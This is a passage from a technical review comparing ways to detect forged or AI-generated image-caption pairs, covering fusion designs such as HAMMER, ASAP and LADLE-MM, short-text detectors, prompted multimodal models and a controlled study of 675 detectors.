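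Guan and colleagues reached an AUROC of 99% with a small neural network, but their task was to recognize harmful pairs, such as an innocent street photo with a threatening caption. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well the network would detect forgeries.

The best way to combine the embeddings depends on what the labels mean. *Humor, Art, or Misinformation?* (Skoularikis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2025) sorted posts with AI-generated images into the three categories in its title. The study gave the same small neural network different combinations of CLIP embeddings and averaged the results of ten training runs for each.

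| Input to the classifier | Accuracy (guessing: 33%) |
|---|---|
| Image only | 62.9% |
| Text only | 65.4% |
| Joined end to end | 71.6% |
| Sum | 69.6% |
| Difference | 65.5% |
| Product | 59.7% |
| Embeddings with their sum, difference and product | 71.4% |

The product of the text and image embeddings alone did worse than the text alone. Multiplication loses information about each embedding, since two negative numbers give the same product as two positive ones. The lost information can include the caption's tone, which is a good clue to whether a post is a joke. But in Biamby and colleagues' tests, where the label depended on whether the text and image matched, the product beat the joined embeddings.

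### Letting words and patches interact

CLIP's similarity score can miss a small edit because it compares a single embedding of the caption with a single embedding of the photo. ViLT, a 2021 model, avoids this by processing the caption's words and the photo's patches together in one transformer. The transformer is a stack of attention layers in which each word or patch collects information from all the others.

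Attention is a weighted average. The network turns the embedding of each word or patch into three vectors: a query, a key and a value. For an item with query *q*, the new information is

Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*u*ⱼ, where *a*ⱼ = exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ / √*D*) / Σₘ exp(*q* · *k*ₘ / √*D*).

Here *k*ⱼ and *u*ⱼ are the key and value of item *j*, and *D* is the length of the key. Suppose the caption contains the word "boat" and the photo has only two patches, one showing a boat and one showing sky. If the scaled products *q* · *k*ⱼ / √*D* are 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so most of the new information added to "boat" comes from the boat patch.

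ViLT can solve the swapped-caption case because its attention weights depend on products of word and patch vectors. The vector for "boat" therefore receives different information from a photo with a boat than from a photo of a library. However, Hessel and Lee's experiments showed that a model that can use such interactions may not learn to do so.

Cross-attention can solve the case for the same reason. It usually follows two separate encoders, one for text and one for images, and takes its queries from one modality and its keys and values from the other. Each word collects information from the photo if the queries come from the text, and each image patch collects information from the caption if they come from the image.

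### HAMMER, step by step

Shao and colleagues built HAMMER, a detector for DGM4, their dataset of news pairs with edited faces and captions. HAMMER uses cross-attention in both directions. Its image encoder produces an embedding for each patch and a summary embedding for the whole photo, and its text encoder does the same for each word and the whole caption.

**Aligning the encoders.** The first part of the training is contrastive, like CLIP's, but it also pushes manipulated pairs apart. For a photo *I* and its genuine caption *T*⁺, the loss is

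*L* = −log [exp(*S*(*I*, *T*⁺)/τ) / Σₖ exp(*S*(*I*, *T*ₖ⁻)/τ)]

*S* is the dot product of the two summary embeddings, after a learned layer has reduced each to 256 numbers. The constant τ plays the role of 1/*k* in CLIP's loss. The sum covers 65,536 negative examples, which include captions of other photos and captions from manipulated pairs. (The standard version of this loss also includes *T*⁺ in the sum.)

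No ordinary batch is that large, so HAMMER keeps a queue of recent embeddings. Slowly changing copies of the encoders produce these embeddings, so older and newer ones stay comparable. The full contrastive loss averages four versions: image to text, text to image, image to image and text to text.

Suppose a forger has put the rival's face on the mayor's body and left the caption unchanged. Ordinary contrastive training would treat the photo and caption as a match, but HAMMER's training pushes their embeddings apart, even though the street, boat and water still match the caption.

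**Locating the edited face.** The patches supply the queries, and the words supply the keys and values. If *V* stands for the patch embeddings and *W* for the word embeddings, the result is

*U* = Attention(*V*, *W*, *W*) + *V*.

The detector adds information from the caption to each image patch's embedding. Shao and colleagues reason that a swapped face no longer fits the name in the caption, and an altered expression no longer fits the caption's mood. Another attention layer gathers information from all the patches, and a small network uses it to predict the coordinates of a box around the edited face. The loss measures the error in the coordinates and how poorly the predicted box overlaps the correct one.

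To locate altered words, the model uses the caption's words as queries to collect information from the photo through six layers. A small classifier then labels each word as original or altered. In one example, the altered word is "mourn", and the model's attention centres on a smiling face. A slowly changing copy of this part of the model also labels the words, and a second loss keeps the two sets of predictions close, which is meant to reduce overfitting to captions that have little to do with their photos.

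The same six layers update the caption's summary embedding, which then contains information from both the text and the image. One classifier uses this embedding to predict whether the pair is fake, and another identifies which of the four kinds of edit are present.

HAMMER trains all of this together by adding up five losses:

*L* = *L*_contrastive + *L*_box + *L*_words + *L*_type + *L*_fake

### HAMMER's results on DGM4

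Shao and colleagues compared HAMMER with ViLT and CLIP, after adding the same kinds of outputs to both. They also gave CLIP cross-attention layers, so all three models use early fusion. The adapted CLIP was 76.40% accurate, ViLT 78.38% and HAMMER 86.39%. Labeling every pair fake would be about 66% accurate.

HAMMER's 8-point lead over ViLT does not come only from how it combines text and image, because the models also had different encoders and training. Trained with only the real-or-fake loss, HAMMER reached 83.81% accuracy, so the other four losses account for 2.6 points of the lead.

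The contrastive loss made little difference to detection. Accuracy was 86.01% without it, 86.24% with an ordinary version and 86.39% with the version that pushes manipulated pairs apart. HAMMER located altered words slightly better with the ordinary version.

This loss pushes a whole photo away from a whole caption even when only a face or a word is wrong, which may be a problem. The later model HAMMER++ therefore also compares each summary embedding with the individual patches or words of the other modality. In the longer paper, Shao and colleagues report an accuracy of 86.66% for HAMMER++, only 0.27 points higher than HAMMER's. The F1 for locating altered words was 72.59%, compared with 71.35% for HAMMER.

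The most informative experiment removed one modality at a time. The team tested image forgeries and text forgeries separately.

| | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Image forgeries, photo and caption | 94.40% | 86.80% |
| Image forgeries, photo only | 93.96% | 86.13% |
| Text forgeries, photo and caption | 93.44% | 87.39% |
| Text forgeries, caption only | 75.67% | 72.17% |

The caption barely helped to detect image forgeries or locate the edited face. The average overlap between the predicted and correct boxes was 75.58% without the caption and 75.69% with it. Face editing leaves traces in the pixels, and a model cannot notice that a swapped face does not fit a name unless it knows what the named person looks like.

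The photo-only version of HAMMER also did better than two specialized deepfake detectors, which had AUROCs of 91.80% and 91.31%. HAMMER kept most of its lead over these detectors without any text, although Shao and colleagues suggest that training on both modalities explains the lead.

Most text forgeries are genuine captions from other photos, so the detector has to compare the caption with the photo. Without the photo, F1 for locating the altered words fell from 72.08% to 37.77%.

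The 18-point drop in AUROC somewhat overstates the value of fusion, because HAMMER without images is a weak text detector. BERT and LUKE, two text-only models that the team also trained on DGM4, reached 80.82% and 81.39%. HAMMER with images scored 12 points higher than LUKE.

Even these text-only scores are higher than the dataset's design would suggest. About 30% of the text edits in DGM4 replace sentiment words, and the rest swap whole captions. If the test had the same proportions, a text-only model that detected every sentiment edit and guessed on the swaps would have an AUROC of about 65%. The swapped captions therefore probably contain some clue too, perhaps because every swapped caption has to name a person, while original captions may not.

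HAMMER's errors also show that it depends on contradictions between text and image. It sometimes flags genuine captions that report a person's comments or intentions, which a photo cannot show. In one fake, an altered caption at first conflicted with the mood of the photo. Editing the face removed part of that conflict and made the forgery much harder to detect.

### Was fusion the bottleneck?

Adapted CLIP had cross-attention, yet its AUROC on DGM4 was only 83.22%, possibly because its image features lacked the information needed to recognize an edited face. If so, a better way of combining text and image would not help much.

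*M4-BLIP* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) finds the faces in a photo, crops them and passes them through a network already trained to recognize fake faces. It combines the caption with these face features and, separately, with features of the whole photo, then merges the two results using cross-attention. Adding the face features and this fusion step to CLIP raised its AUROC to 92.01%, almost as high as HAMMER's 93.19%.

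This strongly suggests that CLIP did badly largely because it lacked face information. About 81% of the fakes in DGM4 contain an edited face, so a detector that is poor at examining faces will do badly whatever its fusion method. HAMMER's photo-only results also fit this explanation.

The experiment does not settle the question, because it changed the features and the fusion method at once. Testing CLIP with the new fusion step but without face features would have separated the two effects. Even with the new fusion step, F1 for locating altered words fell from 32.03% to 19.68%, which is hard to explain if better comparison of text and image caused the gain.

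AUROC is the safest figure to use here because the others may include a copying error. Wu and colleagues report the same accuracy, 86.92%, for CLIP with face features as for their full M4-BLIP model, and another number from the full model's results appears in the CLIP row under a different measure.

M4-BLIP uses BLIP-2, a newer model trained on images and text, instead of CLIP. With the caption and whole-photo features, its AUROC was 89.96%. With the caption and face features, it was only 81.73%, probably because a cropped face shows little of the scene that a swapped caption would contradict. With the caption and both kinds of features, it was 94.10%.

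### What later designs changed

The table shows how the main early-fusion models score on DGM4. "Face box" is the average overlap between the predicted and correct boxes, and "words" is the F1 for locating altered words.

| Model | AUROC | Accuracy | Face box | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with cross-attention | 83.22% | 76.40% | 49.51% | 32.03% |
| ViLT | 85.16% | 78.38% | 59.32% | 57.00% |
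| HAMMER | 93.19% | 86.39% | 76.45% | 71.35% |
| HAMMER++ | 93.33% | 86.66% | 76.46% | 72.59% |
| Two-way cross-attention (2023) | 95.11% | 88.75% | 80.83% | 73.44% |
| ASAP | 94.38% | 87.71% | 77.35% | 76.52% |
| M4-BLIP | 94.10% | 86.92% | Not predicted | 76.87% |
| LADLE-MM | 92.20% | 83.84% | Not predicted | Not predicted |

The most accurate detector in the table is also one of the oldest, from Wang, Liu and colleagues' *Exploiting Modality-Specific Features for Multi-Modal Manipulation Detection and Grounding* (2023). HAMMER's final layers update the representations of words with information from the photo but leave those of the image patches unchanged, while the 2023 detector updates both. It also has separate classifiers for image edits and text edits to prevent modality competition, in which a model learns to use one modality well and neglects the other.

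These changes explain only part of the improvement. A simpler version without two-way attention, separate classifiers or the modules for locating edits already had an AUROC of 94.25%, about a point above HAMMER, probably because it started from the weights of METER, another model trained on images and text. The separate classifiers added only 0.17 points. The text branch mattered more for locating altered words, and removing it lowered F1 on that task from 73.44% to 46.58%.

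*ASAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the model extra text during training. An edited photo and its caption no longer match, so they are of little use for teaching a model what a match looks like. The team therefore had a multimodal language model describe every training photo. These descriptions fit even the edited photos, so every item can contribute a matching pair to the contrastive training.

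A second language model read each original caption, without the photo, and described what the photo should show. ASAP treats this description as a match only if nobody has altered the photo or caption. ASAP needs neither kind of generated text after training, so they add no computation when it runs.

ASAP also changes the cross-attention. Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary cross-attention misses contradictions because its weights increase with similarity. The word "celebrating" is unlike an unhappy face, so the attention weight between them is low, even though the detector needs to find that conflict. ASAP adds a loss that raises the attention weights for fake patches and words, which are labeled in the training data.

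The argument is reasonable but incomplete. Queries and keys come from learned transformations, so a network can learn to connect "celebrating" with faces of any expression. The results also suggest that the problem is small. A retrained HAMMER reached 86.23% accuracy. Adding the generated texts raised this to 87.53%, but adding the attention loss as well raised it only to 87.59%. A further loss that helps to identify edited patches brought it to 87.71%. The generated texts therefore account for 1.30 points of ASAP's 1.48-point gain in accuracy.

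*LADLE-MM* (Cardullo, Teglia and Amerini, 2025) is designed to need fewer resources, and it was trained without the boxes and word labels that HAMMER uses. It has an image encoder, a text encoder and a frozen copy of BLIP, which processes the photo and caption together. Each of its six fusion blocks adds information from the image encoder and BLIP to the representations of the words.

The team first trained four versions of LADLE-MM, one on each news outlet in DGM4, then averaged their weights and continued training on the whole dataset. LADLE-MM has 89 million trainable weights, compared with 228 million for HAMMER.

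Most of LADLE-MM's ability depends on BLIP, a model that has already learned to match text with images. Without BLIP, accuracy fell from 83.84% to 70.96%, only about 5 points better than labeling everything fake. LADLE-MM also needs enough layers to use BLIP's output, since reducing the six fusion blocks to three lowered accuracy to 72.52%. Starting without the averaged weights lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points.

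Cardullo and colleagues report that HAMMER, trained without boxes or word labels, reached only 80.26%. But Shao and colleagues' own version, trained with only the real-or-fake loss, scored 83.81%, almost the same as LADLE-MM. LADLE-MM's AUROC was still about a point higher. Overall, LADLE-MM matches HAMMER with fewer resources but may not be much better.

LADLE-MM's most striking result is 79.6% accuracy on VERITE, the benchmark of real photos with true and false captions, after training only on DGM4. The best of the other systems in the paper's comparison scored 73.75%, but LADLE-MM's test probably used a different set of pairs. The other systems' accuracies are all multiples of 0.25%, which suggests a test with 400 pairs, and no whole number of correct answers out of 400 gives 79.6%. If LADLE-MM's test used all 1,000 pairs, about two-thirds of which are false, a program that called every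 pair false would score 66%. The result is still promising, but the comparison does not show that LADLE-MM is better than the other systems.

### What early fusion costs

Early fusion requires labeled pairs for training, and HAMMER also requires labels that mark the edited face and the changed words. DGM4 includes these extra labels because software made the edits. People would have to add them by hand to fakes from social media. LADLE-MM doesn't need them, but its contrastive loss still requires the original version of each manipulated pair, which is often unavailable for real forgeries.

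Large fusion models also need more computing power than small classifiers on frozen embeddings. Shao and colleagues used eight V100 graphics cards, and Zhang and colleagues used eight RTX 4090s, while Sharma and Patil needed only one modest card.

The design also affects how much computation it takes to check many text-image pairs. To compare one photo with 1,000 captions, a detector that joins embeddings encodes the photo once and then runs only a small classifier for each caption. ViLT has to run its whole network 1,000 times. A model with two encoders and cross-attention falls in between because it can reuse the encoders' output but must rerun the fusion layers for each caption.

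The most serious problem is overfitting to one dataset. HAMMER's AUROC was 64.52% on FaceForensics++, a collection of manipulated faces, compared with 93.19% on DGM4. Two deepfake detectors in the same test scored 60.17% and 61.65%, so the problem is not limited to models that combine text and image.

Wang and colleagues trained their own detector and HAMMER on DGM4, then tested both on Fakeddit, a collection of Reddit posts. Their detector reached an AUROC of 64.26%, and HAMMER reached 62.81%. They present this as evidence that their method generalizes, but the 1.5-point lead is small compared with the roughly 30 points that both detectors dropped from their DGM4 scores. Some of that drop is due to Fakeddit defining "fake" differently, since it includes kinds of misleading posts that DGM4 does not.

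Simple fusion does not prevent overfitting either. Skoularikis and colleagues trained their classifiers on real posts whose images they had recreated with Stable Diffusion. The best classifier, which just joined two frozen CLIP embeddings, was 96.6% accurate on held-out posts of the same kind but 71.6% on AI-generated images that people had shared.

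## Can a detector work without any trained fusion?

Researchers have no agreed definition of "fusion-free". If the term only rules out trained merging, even averaging two scores or setting a threshold on CLIP's similarity score qualifies. The two designs in this section go further in avoiding fusion. One runs an image detector and a text detector separately, and either reports both verdicts or flags the pair if either detector detects a fake. The other gives the whole post to a pretrained multimodal language model and asks whether the post is fake.

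### Flagging a pair if either detector fires

A moderator can work with two separate verdicts, but an automatic filter needs one answer. A simple rule is to flag the pair if either detector gives a positive result. This suits a definition that counts a pair as fake if any part of it is synthetic.

Suppose a pair is flagged when either the image detector or the text detector flags its part. Each detector catches 80% of synthetic items and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones, and their errors are independent. If only the image is synthetic, the pair goes undetected when the image detector misses it and the text detector raises no false alarm. This happens 0.20 × 0.95, or 19%, of the time, so the rule catches 81% of such pairs. If both parts are synthetic, both detectors miss 4% of the time. A genuine pair passes when neither detector raises a false alarm, which happens 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%,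 of the time.

| Share of pairs flagged | If either detector fires | Only if both fire |
|---|---|---|
| One synthetic part | 81% | 4% |
| Two synthetic parts | 96% | 64% |
| Genuine | 9.75% | 0.25% |

The false alarms matter most when fakes are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pairs are fake, each with one synthetic part. The rule flags 81 of the fakes and about 965 genuine pairs, so only about 8% of its flags are right. If the synthetic part were always the picture, the image detector alone would catch 80 fakes and wrongly flag 495 genuine pairs. Adding the text detector would then catch one more fake and add 470 false alarms. The text detector helps much more if half of the fakes have only synthetic text, because the image detector alone would then flag about 43 of the 100 fakes instead of 81.

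Assuming independent errors makes little difference here. The rule would flag 5% of genuine pairs if the two detectors always raised false alarms on the same ones, and 10% if they never did. Even in the best case, fewer than 15% of the flags would be correct. A developer who wants a combined false-alarm rate of 5% has to set each detector to about 2.5%, which lowers the share of fakes caught.

Flagging an item when either of two detectors fires makes more sense when a miss is far worse than a false alarm. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) does this with an image detector and a caption detector to find pictures of children in collections of captioned images.

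### Separate checks at TrueMedia

Georgetown University's TrueMedia is a working example of separate checks. Oren Etzioni founded it as a nonprofit to identify deepfakes during the 2024 election season, and Georgetown took it over in December 2025, according to TrueMedia. It is relaunching as a closed beta.

TrueMedia's *How It Works* describes two checks that users can choose between. The authenticity check takes a file or a link to a social media post and assesses whether an image or audio recording is AI-generated or manipulated. The veracity check takes pasted text and assesses whether it is true. Several detectors contribute to the results, and TrueMedia's *Tools* says that a person checks every decision a model makes.

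An out-of-context pair, such as the flood photo with the dam-collapse caption, could pass both checks, although a human reviewer who saw the whole post might notice the mismatch.

TrueMedia's text check does not test whether a machine wrote the text. That is sensible for captions, because a language model can write an accurate one and machine authorship is hard to detect in so few words.

### Why machine-written captions are hard to detect

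Many text detectors give each token a score and average the scores. One example is Binoculars, which compares how well two language models predict the text. An average over a few tokens varies a lot by chance, so the scores of short human and machine texts overlap. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, derive the minimum number of tokens *n* that such a detector needs:

*n* = (1/*ρ*) · ((*a*σ₀ + *c*σ₁) / (μ₁ − μ₀))²

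Here μ₀ and μ₁ are the average token scores for human and machine text, and σ₀ and σ₁ are their standard deviations. The constants *a* and *c* depend on the error rates the developer wants. For 1% false alarms and 80% of machine texts caught, they are 2.33 and 0.84. The factor *ρ*, which is at most 1, accounts for dependence between neighboring tokens. If the averages differ by 0.25, both standard deviations are 1 and *ρ* is 0.54, the detector needs 298 tokens. Halving the difference would quadruple that length.

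Janga and Zhan also tested real detectors on encyclopedia, news and review texts, with machine versions from two small open models. The table shows the results for Binoculars, the best of the three they tried. For the middle column, they set a separate threshold for each length, aiming for 5% false alarms. For the last column, they used the 200-token threshold at every length.

| Tokens | Machine texts caught, threshold set for this length | Human texts wrongly flagged, threshold set for 200 tokens |
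|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5% | 29.4% |
| 20 | 13.0% | 24.0% |
| 50 | 21.6% | 16.7% |
| 100 | 29.3% | 19.1% |
| 200 | 59.1% | 6.8% |

A 15-word caption has roughly 20 tokens. If the text detector catches 13% of machine-written captions instead of 80%, the either-part rule flags only 17% of pairs in which only the caption is synthetic. It still flags 9.75% of genuine pairs. With the threshold for 200 tokens, it would flag about 28% of genuine pairs.

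Short text was also difficult in other tests, though not always for the same detectors. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) set thresholds for 1% false alarms and shortened the texts to 50 words. Fast-DetectGPT then caught 32% of machine texts, down from 72%. The share caught by another detector, RADAR, rose from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of the human texts. Binoculars remained stable, unlike in Janga and Zhan's experiment, so length is probably not the only factor. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), the most common length among missed machine texts was 14 words.

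Training on similar text helps a great deal. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had language models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users, then trained detectors on the output. For messages of up to 50 characters, the best detector had an AUROC of 92.2%, compared with 61.5% for Binoculars. But on posts by real Twitter bots, which were absent from the training data, no detector exceeded 72.2% on single messages of any length. Averaging the scores of 20 messages from each account raised one detector's AUROC to about 97%, so a platform can learn more from an account's history than from one caption.

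The newest language models may be better than specialized detectors at telling human authors from AI. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested models including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon on this task and concluded that they need only one text to do it. That text can still be much longer than a caption, so the result does not remove the problem of length.

### Asking a multimodal language model

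A multimodal language model can compare the caption with the photo, which two separate detectors cannot do. In a common design, an image encoder turns the photo into embeddings, and a small projection layer converts them into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes them together with the caption. Its attention layers combine the two by letting each item draw on earlier ones. The model counts as having no trained fusion only because its developers trained it for general use, not for detecting forgeries.

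Yang, Yan and colleagues at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University give examples of image-only and whole-post prompts in *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026). The image-only prompt asks whether the image looks real or fake. The whole-post prompt adds the title, the body text, any words in the picture and the transcript of any video, then asks whether the post is AI-generated and tells the model to pay attention to the image. Yang and colleagues do not compare the two prompts on the same posts, so their results do not show how much the text helps a prompted model.

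Their benchmark results do show a large gap between prompting and fine-tuning. The two benchmarks, FakeClue and LOKI, contain real and synthetic images.

| | FakeClue, accuracy | LOKI, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Seven prompted models | 40.4%–57.8% | 25.3%–63.4% |
| Three open models, fine-tuned on FakeClue | 94.6%–95.6% | 74.8%–80.2% |
| Yang and colleagues' model, fine-tuned on FakeClue | 98.6% | 83.9% |

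The prompted models, which include GPT-4o, date from 2024, so the table is weak evidence of what prompting can do now. A fine-tuned system no longer counts as fusion-free, because fine-tuning adjusts a network that merges text and image.

The team fine-tuned another version of their model, which has about 3 billion parameters, on 200,000 social media posts, 30,000 of them labeled AI-generated. On posts from Facebook, Instagram and Threads, 88.6% of its flags were right, and it caught 85.3% of the AI-generated posts. If 15% of the test posts were AI-generated, as in the training data, it wrongly flagged about 2% of the others. With the same error rates, only about 31% of its flags would be right if 1% of posts were AI-generated.

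This model learned to rely on text unless the team randomly removed 90% of the text during training. Without this step, precision rose to 95.6% but the share of AI-generated posts caught fell to 50.0%. The labels help explain why, because the team labeled a post AI-generated if its text or comments contained terms such as "Midjourney" or "AI art", or if an earlier version of the model predicted such a term. They then grouped similar posts and had people confirm the main groups.

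The test posts came from the same process, which is a serious limitation for forgery detection. Someone passing off a generated picture as a news photo will not tag it "AI art", so the test set may contain few such posts or have some mislabeled as genuine. The model also flagged some human-made posts as AI-generated because their text mentioned AI tools.

### Adding examples to the prompt

Another way to help a prompted model is to show it labeled examples before the pair it has to judge. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Multimodal Deepfake Detection via Graph Reasoning*, use a graph to choose the examples:

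1. They take 100 random pairs from the DGM4 training data.
2. CLIP encoders compare these with the new pair, and the system keeps the 50 most similar.
3. The system builds a graph that links similar examples to each other and to the new pair. It uses image similarity, text similarity and the two together.
4. A score spreads from the new pair along the links. An example can score well through a direct link or through other examples that resemble it.
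5. The three highest-scoring examples go into the prompt, and the language model gives its verdict.

"Training-free" is only partly accurate. The language model's weights never change, but the team fine-tuned the CLIP encoders on DGM4, which also supplies the examples and the test data. The fine-tuning seems to have mattered less than the examples themselves. On face swaps, Qwen2.5-VL was 47.5% accurate without examples, 53.2% with examples that an ordinary frozen CLIP helped to choose, and 54.3% when the fine-tuned CLIP helped instead.

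None of these results is much better than guessing, which would score 50% because the test had equal numbers of forged and original pairs. Across all four kinds of edit, the method raised Qwen2.5-VL from 49.7% to 53.1%, the best result among seven open models. Five of the others stayed below 50% even with the examples. HAMMER, the early-fusion detector trained on DGM4, was 86% accurate on the full test set, although that set has a different mix of real and fake pairs. The seven models were small, and the experiment does not show how a much stronger model would use the same examples.

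### When the caption changes what the model reports

The main objection to showing a model the whole post is that the caption may influence its description of the picture. A forger controls the caption and could use it to explain away something odd in the image.

*Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested this with 499 pictures of scenes that defy common sense. Each came with a question about the picture and a false sentence supporting the common-sense answer. In one condition, the model received the picture, question and sentence together. In another, it first described the picture without seeing the sentence, and a second call to the model then answered the question using the description and the sentence.

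| Accuracy | Image and question only | With false sentence | Describes first, then sees sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 7.9% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 56.3% | 66.7% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 35.7% | 41.7% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 52.3% | 79.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1% | 49.3% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 56.2% | 77.8% | 68.0% |

GPT-5.1 gave answers that matched the false sentence 92% of the time. The other five models became more accurate with the false sentence, perhaps because it mentioned the part of the scene that mattered. They were also prompted to prioritize the image, which may have helped. Still, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-Thinking followed the false sentence in about 54% of cases.

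The wording of the false sentences made a large difference. Gemini wrote the original ones, and when GPT-4o wrote new ones for 100 of the pictures, GPT-5.1 reached 68.0%. A caption's influence therefore depends on both the model and how the falsehood is worded.

Much of the improvement in the last column comes from splitting the task in two. GPT-5.1 reached 63.7% when it saw the sentence during both steps. Hiding the sentence from the first step added another 20.5 points for GPT-5.1 but lowered Kimi-K2.5's accuracy by 5 points.

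The models answered questions about strange pictures and none had to detect a forgery, but the results support trying the two-step method on suspicious posts. A model could describe the flood photo before reading the caption that says who is in it, then check the description against the caption. This restores some of the separation between image and text checks while still letting the model compare the two.

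### What newer models can do

Prompted models have become much better at recognizing synthetic pictures. In *Towards Explainable Fake Image Detection with Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Ji, Zhan and colleagues (2025) reported 93.4% accuracy for GPT-4o on 2,000 images, compared with 86.3% for the best human. They combined six prompts, covering features such as common defects, violations of common sense and missing parts of objects. But GPT-4o's accuracy on FakeClue was only 47.4%, so its results depend heavily on the images and the prompts.

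Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, tested 19 models on 66 real portraits and 132 synthetic versions of them. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on real and synthetic portraits), at 92.8%, compared with 88.6% for Claude Fable 5 and an average of 88.5% for people in their twenties. Claude Fable 5 caught all 132 fakes but mistook 15 of the 66 real photos for fakes, while GPT-5.6 Sol missed 17 fakes and mistook one real photo for a fake.

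On a platform where 1% of portraits were fake, about 4% of the portraits Fable 5 flagged would be fake, compared with about 37% of those Sol flagged, though Sol's figure depends on a single false alarm. Fable 5 was slightly better than Sol at separating real from fake, but it scored low because it answered "AI" so readily. Across the 19 models, repeating the test with different labeled examples in the prompt changed the answer at least once for about a quarter of the portraits.

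The synthetic portraits in that test date from July 2025. *Beyond Generation* (Salamon, Franqueira and Li, 2026) used faces from newer generators, including Gemini 3 and GPT-Image-1.5. Given a real face and a synthetic one together, GPT-5.2 picked out the synthetic one 82.5% of the time on average. A moderator's task is harder, because a post does not come with a real photo for comparison.

Both portrait tests left out captions and news events, which are a large part of judging a post. In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) ran a test closer to ordinary use, asking chatbots about fake content and false claims that were circulating online. Several chatbots repeated misinformation, sometimes even after Full Fact had published a correction.

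## How much does the choice of fusion matter in controlled tests?

HAMMER, M4-BLIP and LADLE-MM differ in their encoders and training as well as in how they combine text and image, so we can learn little about fusion by comparing their scores. A controlled test changes one part of the detector at a time. Sharma and Patil did this on a large scale in September 2026. Early fusion came out slightly ahead, but most of its lead disappears when the results are separated by classifier.

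### 675 detectors from interchangeable parts

Each detector in the study has an image encoder, a text encoder, a fusion method and a classifier. The five image encoders are VGG-16, ResNet-50, ViT-B/16, and the image halves of CLIP ViT-B/32 and SigLIP. The five text encoders are BERT, its smaller version DistilBERT, SBERT (which specializes in whole sentences), and the text halves of CLIP and SigLIP. The three classifiers are logistic regression, which is linear, and random forest and XGBoost, which both build many decision trees.

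With three fusion methods, this gives 225 combinations. Sharma and Patil trained each one on MMFakeBench, MiRAGeNews and VLDBench, producing 675 detectors. They then tested every detector with the text removed, with the image removed, and on each of the two datasets it had not seen. That brought the total to 3,375 evaluations.

The paper's "mid" and "late" methods, which combine scores or probabilities, are both late fusion in the usual sense, and their average results are almost identical.

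Early fusion had an average macro-precision of 76.02%, compared with 74.23% for joined scores and 74.09% for joined probabilities. Its accuracy was only about one point higher than that of joined probabilities (76.87% against 75.91%). Early fusion was the best of the three methods in 136 of 225 matched comparisons, or 60%.

### Where early fusion's lead comes from

The table compares the classifiers by macro-precision, averaged over the three datasets. The comparison is based on the paper's detailed results and does not appear in its summary.

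| Classifier | Joined embeddings (early) | Joined scores | Joined probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 75.6% | 77.0% | 76.7% |
| XGBoost | 77.0% | 76.1% | 75.9% |
| Random forest | 75.5% | 69.6% | 69.6% |

Nearly all of early fusion's lead comes from random forest. Early fusion was the worst of the three methods with logistic regression and about one point better than the others with XGBoost. Early fusion and joined probabilities both averaged 76.3% across these two classifiers. Sharma and Patil advise against random forest, which was the weakest classifier on every dataset. A developer who takes that advice has little reason to prefer early fusion on these datasets.

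Random forest probably does badly in late fusion because the combiner receives only a few numbers. Deep decision trees can split this small space into tiny regions that fit the noise in the training scores. Ting and Witten's decision-tree combiner also did badly when it received probabilities.

On MMFakeBench, early fusion gained 3.1 points of macro-precision over joined probabilities (late fusion) but only 0.3 points of accuracy. The macro-precision gain is also mostly due to random forest, whose macro-precision rose from 68.0% with late fusion to 77.2% with early fusion, while its accuracy rose only from 73.2% to 74.7%. One possible explanation is that the early version rarely answered "genuine" on a dataset where 70% of pairs are fake. Its few "genuine" verdicts could then be very precise without raising accuracy much.

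Early fusion's overall lead is highly significant in the paper's statistical tests. But the 225 comparisons reuse the same three datasets and the same few encoders, so they are far from independent. The tests show that the lead is consistent across these datasets and encoders, but they are much weaker evidence that it would appear on a fourth dataset. Sharma and Patil also warn that averaging over so many detectors can make a difference statistically significant even when it is too small to be useful.

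### The image encoder matters more

Sharma and Patil compared the parts of the detector by averaging the gap between the best and worst option for each part across datasets.

| Part | Spread in macro-precision | Spread in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | 7.46 points | 6.95 points |
| Classifier | 5.32 points | 5.68 points |
| Text encoder | 1.99 points | 1.70 points |
| Fusion method | 1.93 points | 0.97 points |

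SigLIP was the best image encoder, with an average macro-precision of 79.19%, followed by CLIP with 77.43%. Both were trained on images paired with text, but they are also newer than the other three encoders, so training on text may not be why they scored higher. The test used the coarser ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, which may explain why it scored lower than SigLIP.

The spread in scores depends on which options the researchers include. VGG-16, a weak option from 2014, makes the choice of image encoder look more important. Choosing between SigLIP and CLIP changes the score by only 1.8 points, about as much as the choice of fusion. The classifier spread has the same problem, since logistic regression and XGBoost differ by less than 0.1 points overall. The fusion methods are all simple, and two are nearly the same, so a wider range of methods might produce a larger spread.

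The most important option that Sharma and Patil left out is cross-attention. They compared only ways of joining whole-image and whole-text representations, so their results don't show whether a design such as HAMMER's is worth the extra computation.

They also froze every encoder, so the test does not measure what fusion adds when a detector can adapt its features to the task. The newest encoder in the study is from 2023, and DINOv3 has since done much better at recognizing synthetic pictures. They cut all text at 64 tokens, roughly 50 English words, which is enough for a caption but leaves out most of a VLDBench article.

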